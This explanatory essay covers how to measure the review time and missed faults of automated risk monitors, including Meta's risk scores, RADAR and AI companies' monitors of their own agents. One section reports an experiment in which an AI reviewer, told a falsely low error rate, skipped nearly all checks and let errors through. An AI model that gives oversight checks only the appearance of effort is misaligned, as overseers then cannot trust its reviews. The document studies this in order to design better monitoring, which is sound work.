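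*Practitioners' Expectations on Automated Fault Localization* (Kochhar et al., 2016) surveyed 386 practitioners about how far down a ranked list of possible fault locations they would look. Nearly all said no further than the tenth item, and most wanted the fault to be among the first five. If the invented organisation's flags arrive in random order, the first ten include at least one bad output 95% of the time at the higher threshold but only 58% of the time at the lower one. If reviewers stop this early, a simulation that counts every flag as reviewed will overrate the lower threshold.

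Reviewers may also ignore the flags. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed a bug predictor across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behavior. Poor accuracy may not have been the main reason. Boyter (2015) quotes a researcher from the project, who said the algorithm behind Google's version did well when developers judged the code it flagged. The researcher thought bug prediction would be more useful for automated decisions, such as which tests to run first.

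### Five developers and 33 flags at Alibaba

*Effort-aware just-in-time defect identification in practice* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2020) replayed 196,790 code changes from 14 Alibaba projects, training on earlier changes and testing on later ones. The best method overall was CBS+, which classifies changes before sorting them by risk per line. A reviewer who used CBS+ and read 20% of the changed lines would open 29% of the changes and find 48% of the defective ones. Sorting by change size would find 66%, but the reviewer would have to open 86% of the changes. The results were similar to those from open-source projects.

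Yan and colleagues then built a tool from CBS+ and tried it with five developers on one project. Of the 205 changes in one month, the tool flagged 33, which contained 20% of the changed lines. The developers separately marked each flagged change as defective, clean or unknown. When their answers were combined, 11 changes counted as defective, 21 counted as clean, and one was tied.

A third of the flags were therefore right, about twice the project's usual defect rate of 17%. The true precision may have been higher, because the researchers had removed 11 changes whose defects were already known. But the developers knew the tool had flagged everything on the list, which may have made them more suspicious. Nobody timed the reviews or examined the unflagged changes, so the study measured how often developers agreed with the flags, not how much effort the tool saved or how many defects it missed.

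### Meta's risk score on past data

Meta gives each code change a score for how likely it is to cause an outage. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of this score on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023. Only 305 of the changes (0.17%) had caused outages, an even lower fault rate than in the invented organisation. The researchers calculated how many of these outages Meta would have prevented by holding back the riskiest changes. The last column is calculated from their figures.

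| Share of changes held back | Outages caught by logistic regression | Outages caught by the best language model | Changes held back per outage caught, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 26% | 113 |
| 10% | 28% | 42% | 140 |
| 50% | 85% | 89% | 335 |

The language model is much better than chance, but more than 99% of the changes it holds back are harmless. The effort of handling each one is therefore very important, and the study did not measure it.

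Replays become less reliable once a company starts using a risk score. If the score stops a dangerous change and the developer fixes it, no outage follows. The change is then recorded as harmless, and a later model that correctly flags the original version is counted as raising a false alarm. Meta had been using the logistic regression for over nine months when Abreu and colleagues wrote their paper, so its use may have prevented some of the outages they needed as evidence.

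*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar system at Prime Video, which freezes all code releases during live events. On past data, where about 5% of changes caused incidents, the system had 93% precision and 79% recall. If those rates held, then for every 1,000 changes it would block about 43 and release the rest, including about 11 of the 50 that cause incidents. A full freeze would stop all 50, so the paper's suggestion that using the system instead would not compromise safety is hard to accept. A test during live events was planned but had not yet been run.

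### Meta's risk score in use

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used a risk score to relax its code freezes. During one winter holiday period, the score held back 16% of changes, and developers released about a third of those by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, Meta released 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages. Meta (2025) says the score has since helped it eliminate major freezes.

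Meta measured these results in actual use, but it had no control group, and the score probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. On past data, holding back 27% of changes would have caught 38% of outages using experts' lists of important files and 61% using the score. Switching from the lists to the score would therefore have reduced the remaining outages from 62% to 39% of the total, a fall of 37%. Meta reported a larger fall even though it held back fewer changes and released more. Also, developers benefited from shorter waits, which are different from fewer hours of review.

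A reviewer who gets a flag still has to find the problem. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, July 2026) tested highlighting the blocks of code that received the most attention from the risk model. On past outages, the top two blocks made up 26% of the changed lines and included a line responsible for the outage in 54% of cases. A reviewer who read only those blocks would save about three quarters of the reading but miss the fault nearly half the time. Several of the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 26 changes. If the set was that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 73%.

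When Meta showed the highlights to its developers, 48 of the 55 pieces of feedback were negative. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but their complaints were specific. The system highlighted test files and routine code, and it couldn't show whether a highlighted block had raised or lowered the risk score. Liu, Jabre and colleagues did not measure whether the highlights saved time or prevented outages.

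### A randomised trial of extra review

Meta has also run a randomised trial that used its risk score to add review rather than save it. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, covers 15,794 changes over five weeks, all from the riskiest 5%. About half went through ordinary review. For the rest, the system assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience and warned authors who tried to release the change without a suitable reviewer's approval.

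Reviewers of the second group left 6% more comments and authors abandoned 13% more changes, while active reading time rose by only 1%. Unlike at Google, the flags changed what people did, perhaps because each flag came with a named reviewer and a warning that authors had to answer.

It is less clear that the changes became safer. The share that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by about 10%, but this was measured with the same score that had flagged the original versions, and an author could lower that score without removing the fault. Paraspatki and colleagues do not report outages. At the rates in the 2023 data, each half of the trial would have contained about 70 changes that could cause one. A trial of that size has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a one-third reduction.

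### Letting low-risk changes skip human review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a measured saving. It describes RADAR, a system that releases some code changes without human review. Rules first exclude sensitive code. A change's risk score must then fall, by default, among the safest 5% for changes written by people and, in part of the company, the safest 50% for changes from trusted automated sources. Finally, an AI reviewer must find no sign of risk and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. RADAR assessed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them.

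Developers later undid RADAR's changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth as high. These low rates are mostly to be expected because RADAR picks the safest changes, so they don't show that human review would have added nothing. A footnote offers better evidence. It seems to mean that experts reviewed the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

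RADAR saved about 33,000 hours if each of the 331,720 changes would otherwise have had a 6-minute review, but far less if reviewers would have approved most of them at a glance. Adams and colleagues don't report reviewer hours, but they do report that the median time in review, including waiting, was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for changes that people reviewed. They also say that the time from submission to completion fell by "over 330%", which is impossible but may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

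### What the published figures leave out

AI developers' own monitors have a similar gap in their figures, some of which are known only second-hand.

| Monitor | Known figures | Also needed to estimate savings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Comments on 36% of agent-written pull requests, and 46% of comments lead to a change | Minutes spent on each comment, and bugs missed |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Handles 720 permission requests per 10,000 actions and denies 7 | Users' time per request, and dangerous actions among the 713 approved |
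| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | About 1,000 escalated alerts in five months | Minutes per alert, and the share that were real problems |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | About 50 records a week reach researchers | Minutes per record, and bad records that the filters removed |

Auto-review's saving is the easiest to estimate. If a user takes half a minute to answer a permission request, 720 requests take six hours. But people who receive hundreds of requests may approve them without reading them. The monitor then saves less time but may make the agent safer.

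Companies could also publish an approximate false-positive rate on real traffic without extra labeling, because reviewers already learn which flags were false alarms. Nearly all outputs are good, so the rate is close to the number of false alarms divided by the number of outputs. Estimating the number of missed faults, however, requires a random audit.

### Counting time and missed faults together

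*Counting the Bandages* argues that time saved means little without the number of extra faults that get through. Its two measures are

time saved = 1 − (average time with the tool) / (average time without it)

extra faults = P(final work has a fault, with the tool) − P(final work has a fault, without it).

An independent auditor should check both groups' work for remaining faults without knowing which group produced it. If a tool saves time but lets more faults through, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra faults per task gives the break-even time for dealing with each fault. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more faults per 100 tasks is worthwhile if each extra fault takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

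In an earlier experiment, consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Those working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. A study that measured only time would have reported a 30% saving, but GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

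*Counting the Bandages* also models how long a person should spend checking. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − r).

Here q is the probability of a fault, c is the number of minutes lost if it is missed, and r is the number of minutes needed to repair it. Checking isn't worthwhile when q is below q₀, which is about 0.85% with κ = 5, c = 600 and r = 10. An average output in the invented organisation has a 0.5% risk, so it would get no check. A flagged output would get about 17 minutes of review at the higher threshold and 11 at the lower one. A simulation that allows 6 minutes for every review doesn't account for this variation, so its total hours may be wrong even if reviewers follow the ranking perfectly.

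### AI reviewers that checked everything or nothing

The same paper tested whether AI reviewers adjust their checking in this way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings and either no error or one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, which makes a full check worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs have an error.

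When the instructions gave the true error rate, 96% of the 120 reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of the reviews used none. At 5%, just over half used all nine, and at 10% or more, every review did. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so a partial check would have been useful.

In another test, 30% of the briefs had an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and an error got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and still checked nothing. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error.

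This was one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions, but it shows a danger in passing a monitor's score to an AI reviewer. If the score is too low for a new kind of fault, the reviewer may skip the check that would have found it. A team can avoid this by hiding the score from the reviewer or by requiring a minimum number of checks.

### Does cheap AI review remove the need to count effort?

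Suppose an AI reviewer costs 50 cents per output, catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 0.2% of good ones. Checking all of the invented organisation's outputs would cost $5,000 a week, a tenth of the cost of full human review. People would review only about 65 flagged outputs, which would take six and a half hours. With so few flags, it would make little difference whether reviewers ordered them by risk or by risk per minute.

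But someone would have to find out whether the AI reviewer was that good. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the released outputs are bad, people would have to audit about 3,000 of them and find no bad ones. That would take 300 hours, far longer than reviewing the flags. An organisation that replaces its AI model every few months would have to repeat the audit each time.

Some outputs would also cost far more than 50 cents to check, because running a program or tracing a citation takes more computing than reading a paragraph. With enough traffic, the organisation would have to choose which outputs to check thoroughly, and it could rank them by risk per dollar instead of risk per minute.

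AI review can also waste money. In *Counting the Bandages*, a cheaper model wrote briefs and Sonnet checked them, which cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone. The cheaper model had made no errors for Sonnet to catch, and Sonnet let none through when it wrote the briefs alone.

### A trial that would measure the saving

An organisation could test a monitor in a randomised trial like this:

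1. Randomly assign outputs, or whole review teams, to the current way of reviewing or to review with the monitor.
2. Have the software log the active minutes that people spend on each output, including false alarms. Log repair time separately.
3. Take a random sample of everything that each group released, including outputs that nobody reviewed.
4. Have other reviewers label the sample without knowing which group each output came from.
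5. Report the hours spent and bad outputs released per 10,000 outputs. If one group is faster but misses more, report the break-even cost.

Assigning individual outputs gives more precise results, but reviewers may carry habits from one queue to the other. Adams and colleagues also warn that removing low-risk changes can alter the queue for everything else. Assigning teams reduces both problems, but there may be so few teams that one unusually fast team distorts the result. In a simulation in *Counting the Bandages* with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, a standard 95% interval that ignored differences between workers contained the true value only 88% of the time. An interval that accounted for those differences contained it 95% of the time.

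The size of the trial depends on what the monitor replaces. Suppose one group reviews a random tenth of its outputs and the other spends the same hours reviewing outputs that monitor F flags. If reviewers catch every bad output they open, the first group releases 45 bad outputs per 10,000 and the second releases 5. Auditing about 2,400 outputs from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference and take about 490 hours. Comparing F with full review would take about 16,000 audited outputs per group and over 3,000 hours, because the group using F would release 5 bad outputs per 10,000 and the full-review group would release none.

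Deliberately adding bad outputs can reduce this effort for known kinds of fault. About 200 in each group would be enough to tell a 90% catch rate from an 80% one. The organisation should spread them over many weeks to keep faults rare, because people tend to overlook rare faults and might search harder if faults became common.

Review time also varies a lot. In a trial of AI coding tools by the evaluator METR, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, which was only enough to detect a change in time of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would have required about 1,350 tasks.

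Meta already logs reviewers' active reading time and can assign code changes at random. It could send human reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR is about to release, without telling them that RADAR had approved them. The time they spent would show how much review time RADAR saves per change, and the faults they caught would show what it misses. Incidents alone would be too rare to show what RADAR misses. If other changes cause outages at the 2023 rate, and RADAR's changes do so at a fiftieth of that rate, about one in 30,000 of RADAR's changes would cause an outage.
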